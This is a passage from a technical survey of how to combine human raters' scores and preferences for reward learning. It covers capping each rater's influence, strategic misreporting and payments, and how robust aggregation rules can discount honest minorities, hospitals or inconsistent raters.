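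Both figures are for the worst possible pattern of who scores what. For the pattern in the example, following the algorithm step by step shows that 82 raters in each group are enough, which is still far more than judged each pair in HelpSteer2. The formula also becomes useless when two answers are nearly equal. If 300 true scores come from a standard bell curve, the closest two typically differ by about 0.00004, and the formula requires more than a trillion raters per answer.

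Halving $L$ doubles $N_0$, and Allouah and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this trade-off. Part of it looks unavoidable, because they also require at least two answers to have final scores that differ by at least 1. Without that requirement, one could cut each rater's influence tenfold just by dividing every score by ten. If all answers start from the same default score, each rater can widen the gap between two of them by at most $2L$, so a gap of 1 takes at least $1/(2L)$ raters. At $L=0.1$ this minimum is only five raters, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

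### What the simulations found

The experiments used 150 simulated raters and 300 items, with 20 random seeds for each setting. Honest raters shared the same true scores, but each reported them with a randomly chosen scaling factor and offset. In the main experiments, half of the raters never scored the best 20% of items and the other half never scored the worst 20%, to imitate people who review only strong or only weak work. Each rater scored a random share of the rest. Allouah and colleagues measured the correlation between each method's output and the true scores.

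Without attackers, setting $L=0.1$ made Mehestan only slightly less accurate than it was with no cap. Mehestan recovered the true scores well once raters had scored enough items. Neither min-max normalisation followed by a median nor a plain median of the raw scores did so, however many items raters scored.

At the lowest densities, however, min-max normalisation with a median beat Mehestan. Two raters who each score a random 10% of 300 items share three on average. At 3% they share 0.27, so most pairs of raters have no items in common and can't help set each other's scales. Many preference datasets contain only one judgement per comparison, so a developer's raters may well overlap this little.

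In the attack experiment, the density was 10%, and the malicious raters all submitted the same set of random scores, covering every item. Honest raters scored only about 8% of the items, so with 15 attackers among 150 raters, a typical item would have 15 malicious scores and 11 honest ones. Mehestan did badly without a cap, because the attackers could distort the rescaling, and tolerated them better with $L=0.1$. This supports capping the votes on scale as well as the final scores. The test is mild, though, because an attacker could choose far more damaging scores than random ones.

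Further experiments varied the distribution of true scores. When a few items had extreme values, min-max normalisation squeezed all the other scores into a narrow range and performed very poorly, while Mehestan's results worsened less.

### When honest raters disagree

Sparse unanimity guarantees nothing if even one honest rater disagrees. A natural next step would be a rule that always recovers the preferences of a majority of sufficiently active raters, whatever the others submit. Allouah and colleagues conjecture, informally and without proof, that no Lipschitz-resilient rule can do this when ratings are sparse.

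A near-tie shows part of the difficulty. Suppose 51 raters prefer A to B, 50 prefer B to A, and the rule has to put the majority's favourite ahead by at least 1. If one rater in the majority changes sides, the gap has to go from at least +1 to at most −1, a change of at least 2. But replacing one rater's scores can change each answer's score by at most $2L$, so the gap can change by at most $4L$, which is 0.4 at $L=0.1$. A rule could avoid this contradiction by letting the gap shrink as the majority gets narrower. The conjecture doesn't require a minimum gap, so it is a stronger claim than this argument proves.

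### How Tournesol adapted the method

Tournesol's system, Solidago, had to apply Mehestan to thousands of volunteers, many of whom had compared only a few videos. The original algorithm may have to check every pair of videos for every pair of users, which was too slow for frequent updates on the site's four-core server. Hoang and colleagues therefore changed it in several ways.

The biggest change is that 100 calibration users set the scale. They are the users who have compared the most videos among those with a trust score of at least 0.1. The system first puts these users on a common scale and then fits everyone else to them. Most users have compared few of the same videos as each other, but they are more likely to have some in common with a very active user.

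This also means about 1% of active users decide the scale for the rest. Allouah and colleagues had warned that methods with a reference group usually lose Lipschitz resilience, because the result can jump when the group changes. In Solidago, a user who compares enough videos to join the reference group of 100 displaces someone else, so one person's activity can change two people's influence on the scale.

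Solidago also skips min-max normalisation, on the grounds that Tournesol's comparisons, which run from −10 to 10, already give a reasonable scale. Without normalisation, a user's scores can exceed 1, and a small change in the user's factor could then shift a large score substantially. The system therefore tightens the cap on each calibration user's factor in proportion to that user's largest score.

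Another change is that the system tracks how uncertain each score is. It asks how far a user's score for a video could move before their comparisons became clearly less likely, and uses this distance $\Delta$ when combining scores. Instead of always pulling with a strength of 1, a user whose score lies a distance $d$ from the combined score pulls with strength

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{\Delta^2+d^2}}.$$

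The strength is 0.1 for $d=\Delta/10$ and 0.995 for $d=10\Delta$. A rater who has made only a couple of comparisons therefore has little effect unless the combined score is far outside the range those comparisons support. Tournesol's use of a 20th percentile reduces the strength further on one side. The strength never exceeds 1, so the cap still holds.

The system makes two more adjustments, which are the same for every user. It shifts all scores so that 15% of rated videos fall below zero, then divides them by a measure of spread that is robust to outliers, since some scores lie more than 30 standard deviations from the mean. Hoang and colleagues build both adjustments from Lipschitz-resilient quantiles, but their theorem about the final step takes the rescaled scores as given. The setting $L=0.1$ therefore limits the influence a user has by scoring a video, but doesn't cover the influence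 the same user has by shifting the scale.

They tested the system on simulated groups of 30 users, with 100 random seeds. In one experiment, untrustworthy users held preferences opposite to the honest consensus. With a small $L$ in the final step and the system's checks on trust, the scores stayed positively correlated with the truth even when such users were the majority. (The paper prints "trustworthy" here, an evident slip.)

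The other experiment varied how strongly users preferred to rate good videos. This preference made the scores less accurate, most of all when the cap on rescaling was tight, because the system then barely rescaled anyone. In the rescaling step, $L$ ranged from 1 to 100, far above the 0.1 in the final step. Solidago has run on Tournesol since September 2023. The evidence from users is informal. Several active users reported that the site interpreted their comparisons better than before.

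### PEBS: calibrating raters by shrinkage

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) calibrates raters to predict the score each would give, whereas Mehestan rescales raters to combine their scores. PEBS starts from a finished reward model and predicts that rater $j$ will give an answer with reward $r$ a score of $\alpha_j r + \beta_j$. The slope $\alpha_j$ describes how widely the rater spreads their scores, and the offset $\beta_j$ how generous they are.

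A separate fit for each rater would be unreliable for people with few ratings, so PEBS pulls each fit towards the average of all raters:

$$\hat\alpha_j = \omega_j\,\alpha_j^{\text{own}} + (1-\omega_j)\,\alpha_{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}.$$

Here $\tau^2$ measures how much raters truly differ, and $V_j$ measures how noisy rater $j$'s own fit is. Offsets follow the same formula. This method, called empirical-Bayes shrinkage, gives more weight to a rater's own fit as their ratings accumulate. With the variances Raj reports for the PRISM dataset, an offset fitted to six ratings keeps about 56% of its distance from the average, and one fitted to 144 keeps 97%.

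For 1,394 PRISM participants, who scored answers from 0 to 100, the typical prediction error fell from 25.5 points with one calibration for everyone to 23.3 with PEBS, an improvement of 8.6%. Fitting each person separately without shrinkage gave an error of 23.7. The improvement was smaller, 5.9%, on conversations not used to fit the calibration. Most of the improvement came from the offsets, so PEBS mainly learned how generously each person scores. Predictions got worse for 28.1% of participants, and results varied most among those with few ratings.

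The share of pairs in which the model predicted the preferred answer stayed at 68.3%, as expected, because multiplying all rewards by a positive slope and adding a constant doesn't change their order. On MultiPref, where raters choose among a few ordered options instead of giving a score, the error fell by only 0.5%.

PEBS does not cap a rater's influence. It leaves the reward model unchanged, so any distortion a rater introduced through the pooled comparisons remains. Shrinkage also works in the opposite direction to a quota, because it pulls in the fits of raters with few ratings and barely changes those of prolific raters. The population slope is a weighted average in which a rater's weight grows without limit as they give more ratings. An extreme rater can also inflate $\tau^2$, which is based on an ordinary variance, so everyone's fit shrinks less.

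Raj did add adversarial users in a stress test, and PEBS still predicted scores better than separate fits at every level of corruption. The test shows that the predictions hold up on average, but it doesn't establish a limit on what one user can change.

These weaknesses matter more if a developer feeds the calibrated scores back into training, because a rater's slope and offset can then affect what the system learns for everyone. Raj fed the scores back by relabelling preference pairs with the corrected reward and training new models with DPO. Accuracy on people left out of training rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. To limit each rater's influence, a developer could replace the population average and variance with Lipschitz-resilient versions, but would still have to cap each rater's effect on the original reward model.

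## Raters who misreport to get their way

A rater whose influence is capped can still have a reason to lie. If they can move a score by at most 0.1, they may do best by lying to move it the full 0.1. A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. But a strategyproof rule doesn't necessarily cap influence. If a rule always adopts the same rater's preferences, that rater has no reason to lie and nobody else's report matters, so the rule is strategyproof even though one person decides everything.

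### Exaggeration under a mean and a median

Suppose five raters each have an ideal level of caution for medical answers on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ideals are 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9, and each wants the result as close to their own ideal as possible. If all report honestly, the mean is 4.6. The rater whose ideal is 8 can raise it to 5.0 by reporting 10. The limits of the scale prevent any one rater from moving the mean by more than 2 points, but raters can still bring it closer to their ideal by misreporting.

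The other raters have the same incentive. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (2026) proves that when no rater can gain by changing their report, all but at most one exaggerate as much as the scale allows. In this example, three raters report 0 and two report 10, so the mean is 4 and the developer can no longer tell a mild preference from a strong one.

In *Assessing the extent of strategic manipulation for the average voting rule*, Renault and Trannoy derived limits on how far misreporting can move the average in a large group. The shift can be substantial. If 71% of raters have an ideal of 7.1 and the rest have an ideal of 0, the average ideal is about 5. If the first group reports 10 and the second reports 0, the average becomes 7.1, and no rater can bring it closer to their own ideal by changing their report.

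Dropping the highest and lowest scores, as in figure skating, doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. In the example with five raters, this trimmed mean is 4.33 when everyone is honest and 4.67 when the rater whose ideal is 8 reports 10.

The median of the five ideals is 3, and it stays at 3 if the rater whose ideal is 8 reports 10. That rater can move the median only by reporting a number below 3, which pushes the result further from 8. The same reasoning applies to every rater as long as preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each rater has one ideal and likes results less the further they lie from it on either side.

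Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that, for such preferences, the strategyproof rules are essentially medians to which the designer may add fixed dummy scores. The dummies can matter when the number of raters is even. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two raters whose ideals are 0 and 1. If the rule picks the midpoint, the first rater can report −1 and get exactly 0. Adding one dummy score prevents this.

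The regularised median from the section on Lipschitz resilience is also a median with dummy scores, so it caps each rater's influence and is strategyproof for raters who care about a single score. The Lipschitz-robustified mean caps influence but is not strategyproof, because a rater can still shift it by exaggerating within the allowed range. Tournesol's adjustment for uncertainty also restores some incentive to exaggerate, because a user's pull on the combined score grows as their own score moves away from it.

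These results also depend on what raters want. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) assumes that each rater wants the system to select their own report. The median is then not strategyproof, because raters do better by reporting their guess of the median than by reporting what they think.

### Three pulls in two dimensions

A reward usually depends on several features of an answer, so a developer may have to combine raters' lists of weights instead of single scores. With the geometric median, each rater pulls on the result with one unit of force in a direction they choose.

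Raters can gain by lying even if they control only the direction of their pull, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues show with three raters. In a version with numbers, rater A's ideal is the point (0, 0), rater B's is (0, 2), and rater C's is so far to the right that C's pull is always horizontal. Three pulls of equal strength cancel only if they are 120 degrees apart. If everyone is honest, this happens at (0.58, 1), which is 1.15 from B's ideal. If B reports (0, 3) instead, the result moves to (0.87, 1.5), which is 1.00 from B's ideal. B has redirected upward some of the pull that was resisting C, and the result has moved up more than right.

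The gain in this example is a factor of 1.15, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that the factor can be arbitrarily large in other cases. It is largest when the other raters' ideals lie almost along a line, meaning that they disagree a lot about one dimension and very little about the rest. The result moves most easily along that line, so a strategic rater does best by concentrating their pull there. If everybody does this, the reports become more divided along that dimension and carry less and less information about the other dimensions.

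The gain is much smaller under the following conditions:

- There are many raters, and their reports are independent draws from one distribution.
- The distribution has a smooth density and a finite average distance from the origin.
- The reports have at least five dimensions.
- The result resists movement about equally in every direction.

To measure the last condition, let $\Lambda$ be the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix of the average distance, taken at the median. With enough raters, lying then improves a rater's distance from their ideal by at most a factor of about

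$$\frac{1+\Lambda}{2\sqrt{\Lambda}}.$$

This factor is 1 when $\Lambda=1$, so a rater gains nothing by lying. It is 1.25 when $\Lambda=4$ and about 5 when $\Lambda=100$. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give this as the exact value in two dimensions, and Kantorovich's inequality extends it to any number of dimensions. A large factor matters less than it seems when there are many raters, because each can barely move the result. Only a rater whose ideal is already very close to the result can then reduce the distance several times over.

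The formula assumes that raters care equally about every dimension. Raters can gain more by lying if they care most about the divisive dimensions. A developer can rescale the dimensions to compensate, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open how to compute the right scaling, and one scaling may not suit raters with different priorities.

The coordinate-wise median avoids these problems when each dimension can be settled separately, because every dimension then works like the one-dimensional case. But it can combine reasonable reports into an unreasonable result. If three raters each want to give the whole budget to a different project, their reports are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which spends nothing. The geometric median gives each project a third of the budget.

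*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves that this conflict is general. When the answers to the questions constrain one another in more than a simple way, no strategyproof rule can do all four of the following: accept every consistent set of judgements, always return a consistent result, treat all raters alike, and meet a neutrality condition that the ordinary median satisfies.

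### How one strategic rater can ruin a policy

Kleine Buening and colleagues model RLHF with $k$ raters who each label $n$ pairs of answers. Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across raters. As before, strategic raters label every pair according to a false set of weights.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic rater can ruin a policy. In their proof, the developer uses Pessimistic Social Welfare, which fits a reward to each rater's labels, adds the rewards and picks the policy that does best under a cautious estimate of the total.

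Suppose ten raters value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while an eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. If they all report honestly, A's total is 10 and B's is 0.01, so the method picks A. But B includes a list of references, which A lacks and no rater cares about. If the eleventh rater pretends to value references at 11, B's reported total rises to about 11 and the method picks B. The raters' true total reward falls from 10 to 0.01 so that one of them can gain 0.01. More data doesn't help, because the method has already learned the reported preferences correctly, including the fake one.

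The lie works because one rater can claim to care more than the other ten combined. Kleine Buening and colleagues limit the size of each rater's weights, but in their example the honest raters stay far below that limit. If no rater could value an answer at more than 1, the eleventh rater could not overrule the other ten but could still decide a close call.

MaxMin-RLHF, another method, maximises the reward of the least satisfied rater. It is also open to manipulation, because a rater can pretend that a compromise harms them. In one example, a compromise would give two raters a reward of 0.5 each. If one of them claims to dislike a feature they are indifferent to, their own reward rises to 0.75 and the other's falls to 0.375.

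### Why a strategyproof method can be k times worse

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method (one that removes every incentive to lie) with $k$ raters can end up with only about $1/k$ of the best possible average reward. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections with at least three possible winners. If such an election involves no chance and no voter can ever gain by lying, then one fixed voter always gets their favourite.

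The argument turns any election into a reward-learning problem:

1. Let each candidate be a possible answer to a single prompt, with a feature of its own.
2. Turn each voter into a rater who values their first choice at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1 and everything else at almost 0.
3. Elect whichever answer the learning method picks. If raters can't gain by lying to the method, voters can't gain by lying in the election.
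4. By the theorem, the method must then always follow one fixed rater or never pick more than two of the answers.

A method that always follows one rater can do very badly. Suppose there are ten raters and the method follows the first. That rater's favourite answer may be worthless to the other nine, who all prefer the first rater's second choice. The total reward is then about 1, when about 10 was available. A method that only ever picks from two answers also does very badly when every rater wants a third.

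Choosing at random doesn't avoid the problem. Allan Gibbard later proved that strategyproof random rules are mixtures of rules that follow one voter and rules that only choose between two fixed candidates. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the rest, and all ten value the same compromise at 0.99, for a total of 9.9. A rule that follows a randomly chosen rater delivers a total of only about 1, because the compromise is nobody's favourite. With enough possible answers, the two-candidate rules can't reliably choose the compromise either.

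### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues then proposed a method that is approximately strategyproof under an extra assumption. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is a maximum-likelihood estimate, in this case the weights that best explain one rater's labels. It has five steps:

1. Fit a separate list of weights to each rater's labels.
2. Around each list, draw a region that probably contains the weights the rater was using. The region shrinks as the rater supplies more labels.
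3. Pick one list from each rater's region and take the coordinate-wise median. Repeat for every possible choice to get a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its reward under whichever plausible median is least favourable to it.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The extra assumption is that the average features a policy can produce fill a hyperrectangle (a box in any number of dimensions), so the developer can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then sets a feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if the median is negative. Each feature becomes a separate vote between up and down, so a rater gains nothing by exaggerating how much they care.

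Without the box, the median can reward exaggeration. Suppose the system has to choose between a humorous answer and a detailed one.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on humour | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Weight on detail | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Detail has the higher median, so the system gives the detailed answer. Rater 1 prefers humour and can get the humorous answer by reporting a weight of 6 on humour, which raises its median to 6. If an answer could be as humorous and as detailed as anyone liked, all three raters would get both and rater 1 would have no reason to lie. That assumption is strong, because real features often conflict, as detail does with brevity.

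Even with the box, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can give a weight the wrong sign. With high probability, rater $i$ gains at most

$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

by lying, where $d$ is the number of features, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure and $c$ is a constant. The coverage factor $\kappa_i$ is large if the pairs that rater $i$ judged reveal little about some policy the system might adopt. The possible gain shrinks as each rater labels more pairs.

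If all raters are honest, the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + c\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the raters' pairs cover the best policy. The same bound holds if raters exaggerate in the direction of their true preferences, since that can't flip the sign of a median against them.

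Shrinking the second term takes a great deal of data because the term grows with the number of raters. If the number of raters doubles, each must label four times as many pairs to keep the term the same size. For MultiPref's 227 raters with about 184 labels each, $k/\sqrt{n}$ is about 17, before counting features, coverage or constants. Reducing it to 0.1 would take over five million labels from every rater.

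The first term doesn't always shrink as more raters join. The proof that it does relies on a lemma stating that the median of the raters' weights approaches their mean, which is true if the weights are spread symmetrically but can fail if they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −1. The median is 0.1 and the mean is −0.34, however many raters there are. The method then turns the feature up as far as possible, although turning it down would give the highest average reward.

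The paper is purely theoretical, with no experiments to show how the method performs when features conflict or raters supply few labels.

### How far the impossibility reaches

The $k$-fold loss is a worst case over preferences. If all raters agree, for example, a method that follows just one of them loses nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues added "in the worst case" to the abstract of the published version.

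The theorem also applies only when there are at least three possible answers. With only two, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the answer a rater likes less can only help that answer win. The Pessimistic Median relies on this when it turns one choice among many policies into a separate two-way vote on each feature.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use a similar structure without assuming a box. In their model, every question the deployed system faces is a choice between two answers, and raters' rewards are again weighted sums of features. They prove that settling each question by a separate vote is strategyproof if an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. One such rule picks a rater at random for each question and follows their preference.

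This random rule can still lose almost all of the achievable reward. It does worst when a large majority weakly prefers one option and a few people very strongly prefer the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers (2,387 raters for the last). They didn't find it in any of the four datasets, and the random rule lost only a limited fraction of the best possible total. They fitted each rater's preferences from that rater's own choices, so the test measures how much reward the rule loses under those fitted preferences and doesn't show whether real raters would stop lying.

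They also found that ordinary pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof in their model if raters always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions match those in deployment. Siththaranjan and colleagues had shown earlier that RLHF's Borda-like ranking gives raters reasons to misreport. The two results are compatible because they concern different uses of the reward. If the system only chooses between two answers, using the probabilities it learned, a rater who votes for the answer they like less just makes that answer more likely. If it looks for the highest-scoring answer among many, a rater can help their favourite by marking down its main rival. A chatbot trained to maximise reward is closer to the second case.

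Even in the two-answer model, a rater with a mild preference does best by picking their favourite every time, because each label for the other answer makes the system less likely to give the one they prefer.

### Charging raters for their influence

Payments can make honesty worthwhile without restricting preferences or features. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) study a company that trains one model for several groups of customers. They prove that if the company maximises total reported reward and charges nothing for influence, a group can nearly always gain by lying, for example by understating how much it values its least favourite output.

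Their remedy adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment from auction theory, which charges each participant for the loss they impose on the others:

$$p_i = W_{-i}(\text{model trained without } i) - W_{-i}(\text{model trained with } i).$$

Here $W_{-i}$ is the total reward of everyone except $i$, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the example with eleven raters, the lie about references raises the eleventh rater's reward by 0.01 and lowers the others' total reward by 10. Ignoring the penalty, that rater would have to pay 10, so lying would no longer be worthwhile.

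Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B with two simulated groups, one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted funny ones. A second test set the quality of summaries against their faithfulness. A group got a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating how much it differed from the other group, but the payments made honest reporting its best option in every case. To save computation, the team chose among blends of already trained models instead of training a new one for each report.

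Computing the payments exactly takes one extra training run per group, or 227 extra runs if each MultiPref rater counts as a group. To reduce this computation, Sun and colleagues suggest using checkpoints saved during the main run, which weakens the guarantee of honesty, or stopping the extra runs early, which can make some payments negative.

The scheme also suits paying customers better than hired raters. It assumes that everyone can put a monetary value on the model's behaviour, and it charges people more when their honest preferences change the result at others' expense. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, designed charges for raters who state how much probability each answer should get. They also had to assume how raters weigh those charges against the combined result. Kleine Buening and colleagues think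 payments are often impractical.

Developers could instead pay raters a bonus for honesty, but honesty is hard to verify. *How Humans Help LLMs* points out that preferences have no true label to check against, and that the trained model's performance is a late and noisy sign of any one rater's effort. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer prediction, a family of methods that need no true label and can, for instance, pay raters according to how their answers relate to other people's. Such a bonus works on raters who care mainly about the money, but someone who wants to change what the model says about their company or cause may gladly give it up.

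## When a cap silences a minority

A cap can reduce the influence of sincere raters with minority views by discarding how strongly they feel or by treating their position as an outlier. It can also keep the answers they care about near a default score when few other people have judged those answers.

### Sixty raters against forty

Suppose sixty raters score an answer 0, forty score it −5, and all of them are honest. The table gives the combined score under six rules. The last two columns show what happens if the forty feel ten times as strongly, or if only twenty raters object and the other eighty give 0.

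| Rule | Forty give −5 | Forty give −50 | Twenty give −5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | −2 | −20 | −1 |
| 20% trimmed mean | −1.67 | −16.67 | 0 |
| Lipschitz-robustified mean, $L=0.1$ | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Huber estimator, $k=1$ | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.25 |
| Mean clipped to within 1 of zero | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean reflects both how many people object and how strongly. The 20% trimmed mean drops the twenty lowest and twenty highest of the hundred scores and averages the other sixty. If forty people object, twenty of their scores remain in the average, unchanged. If only twenty people object, trimming removes all their scores, and the result is the same as if nobody had objected.

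The clipped mean reflects how many people objected but not how strongly, since it would also be −0.4 if each of the forty had given −1. The median of 0 reflects neither, since it would be the same if all forty had given 0. It would drop to −5 if eleven more of the raters had also given −5.

These differences can change which answer the system chooses. Suppose all hundred raters score a rival answer −1. The system would choose the rival under the mean or the trimmed mean, but the original under the clipped mean or the median. Choosing the original makes each of the sixty raters 1 point better off and each of the other forty 4 points worse off, for a total gain of 60 points and a total loss of 160.

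Whether that choice is a mistake depends on whether a −5 means the same thing from every rater. If the forty simply use a wider range of numbers than other raters, limiting their scores corrects for that difference, but if the answer would harm them, the limit makes the learned reward understate the harm.

Binary comparisons lose the strength of each rater's preference before any cap applies. If each of the hundred raters compared the two answers once, the original would lead by $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.41$, however much the forty dislike it.

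Some rules go further and treat the forty raters as possibly unreliable. A Byzantine-resilient rule designed to tolerate forty bad raters must return exactly 0 here, because the other sixty agree. TriTrust may invert the forty raters' labels.

### When few people can judge an answer

A small group can also lose influence when nobody disagrees with it. Suppose only three raters can read Welsh, and they agree that one Welsh answer deserves a score of 1 and another deserves −1. The regularised median with $L=0.1$ shrinks these scores to 0.3 and −0.3, which preserves their order but reduces the gap from 2 to 0.6. With $\beta=2$, training multiplies the odds in favour of the better answer by 3.3 instead of 55, so the system's behaviour in Welsh changes little.

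Raising $L$ would help both these raters and an attacker. The trade-off may be hard to avoid, since Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient rule can always recover even a majority's preferences from sparse ratings. Recruiting seven more Welsh readers would restore the full gap without loosening the cap.

A developer with a limited budget may not recruit raters from a minority, because feedback from larger groups benefits more people. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) shows that choosing feedback to maximise the average benefit can leave some groups' minimum needs unmet, even when the budget could meet all of them. Giving those groups more weight in the objective can fix this, but someone has to choose the weights.

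### Robust rules can fail without an attacker

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) showed that robust rules can fail even when every participant is honest. They divided images of handwritten digits among 20 simulated computers, with each successive digit rarer than the one before. In one version every computer had a similar mix of digits, and in the other the computers held different digits. The table gives the accuracy of the trained classifier.

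| Rule | Similar data | Different data | Different data, with bucketing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

When the computers held different digits, no computer's data was typical of the whole dataset. Krum and the two medians estimate a typical gradient, so they favored the common digits. According to Karimireddy and his co-authors, models trained with these rules learned only the two or three most common digits.

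Bucketing shuffles the participants' vectors, averages them in small groups and applies the robust rule to the averages. If a developer pairs the hundred raters at random, about 18 pairs average 0, 24 average −2.5 and 8 average −5. The median of these averages is −2.5, which is much closer to the mean of −2 than the ordinary median is.

When scores are averaged in groups before taking the median, one bad rater can spoil a whole group's average. The median of 100 separate scores tolerates 49 attackers, but with pairs, 25 attackers can spoil half of the averages. Smaller minorities need larger groups to affect the median. If ninety raters give 0 and ten give −5, the median of the pairs is still 0. Groups of ten would usually reflect the minority by giving −0.5, the true mean, but five attackers in different groups could then control the result.

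An attacker can also exploit a rule that favors typical data. In the team's "mimic" attack, five of 25 computers copied one honest computer, so nothing they sent looked suspicious. With different data on each computer, Krum's accuracy fell to 37.3% and the coordinate-wise median's to 64.3%, while plain averaging kept 92.7%. Bucketing raised Krum's accuracy to 53.2% and the median's to 78.6%. Someone with several accounts could skew a learned reward in the same way by copying the labels of an honest rater in the majority.

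Centred clipping did well in these tests even without bucketing. How it treats a minority depends on its clipping radius. If it starts from 0 in the sixty–forty example, a radius of 5 gives the mean, −2, and a radius of 1 eventually gives −0.67, the same value as the Huber estimator.

Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid the problem in general. The unavoidable error grows with the share of bad participants and with how much the honest ones differ, because an unusual honest participant can look exactly like an attacker. They found an exception for models flexible enough to fit every honest participant's data at once. A digit classifier can do this, since recognising a 3 doesn't prevent it from recognising an 8, but no model can do it in the sixty–forty example, where a single score would have to equal both 0 and −5.

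### Which hospitals lose influence

Hospitals can train a shared model without pooling patient records by sending only model updates to a server, which combines them using an aggregation rule. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, November 2026) audits eight of these rules on real medical data, in 54,214 training runs. The tasks were predicting heart disease across four hospitals, predicting breast cancer survival across six regions and classifying skin lesions across six centres.

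The audit measured each hospital's influence relative to its nominal share, so a value of 1 means the rule neither discounts nor favours that hospital. In the heart network, the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, had 30 training patients and a relative influence of 0.49 to 0.66 under the unweighted robust rules. In the skin network, the largest centre lost the most influence. It held 53.4% of the images, but its relative influence was 0.48 under the coordinate-wise median and 0.43 under the geometric median, while the smallest centre's rose to about 1.6. These rules discounted the hospital whose updates lay furthest from the others, regardless of its size.

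Losing influence did not always mean worse results. Replacing the average with the median raised accuracy at the worst-served heart hospital from 66.6% to 69.8%, but lowered it at the worst-served skin centre from 43.8% to 37.1%.

Weighting hospitals by their amount of data let the largest skin centre alone determine the model, because a weighted median always follows a participant with more than half of the weight. Accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under a weighted average. When Malkani removed any one of the other five centres from the network, accuracy on that centre's patients fell by at most 0.7 points, because its data had hardly affected the model.

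The same arithmetic applies when a developer weights raters by how many labels each has supplied overall. Suppose three people score an answer, and they have supplied 500, 200 and 100 labels. The first rater has 62.5% of the weight, so the weighted median is always that rater's score. Malkani recommends either applying weights only after a rule has selected or trimmed participants by number, or using centred clipping without weights.

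When a large hospital turns hostile, the model loses that hospital's honest data and is also attacked. To separate these effects, Malkani retrained each network without that hospital, keeping the other hospitals' data in the same order. The fall in accuracy from the full honest network to this control is due to the lost data, and any further fall when the hospital attacks is due to the attack.

| Largest hospital attacks | Rule | Data loss, points | Attack damage, points |
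| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart network | Median | 19.1 | −0.3 |
| Heart network | Median weighted by data | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Skin network | Median | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Skin network | Median weighted by data | 11.4 | 25.1 |

Nearly all the damage in the heart network came from losing honest patients' data, but without the control, the unweighted median would appear to have failed. The data loss also indicates how much damage a filter does when it wrongly removes an honest participant. A developer could run the same test on a group of raters by training a reward without them and checking how well it predicts their preferences.

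Hospitals are an imperfect stand-in for raters. An unusual hospital usually has different patients, and its records show who had the disease, so a good enough model could serve every hospital. Raters can disagree about the same answer with no record to settle it. The networks were also tiny, and all the models were linear or had only a linear part to train. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence about rewards, but the finding that these rules discount distance instead of size should carry over, and the weighted median's failure follows from arithmetic.

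### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Developers often try to remove careless raters, which can also remove a point of view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a filter of this kind changed 18.6% of harm verdicts. The data came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100.

The analysis split raters at the median level of inconsistency. It then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt, from everyone or from one half, and took the majority verdict. According to the appendix, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when raters came only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The published 18.6% is close to 28 of 150, so it probably adds the two results. If so, filtering out inconsistent raters would have reversed 17 of 150 verdicts, or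 11.3%. Even a random half of the raters would change some close verdicts, so some of those reversals may have nothing to do with consistency.

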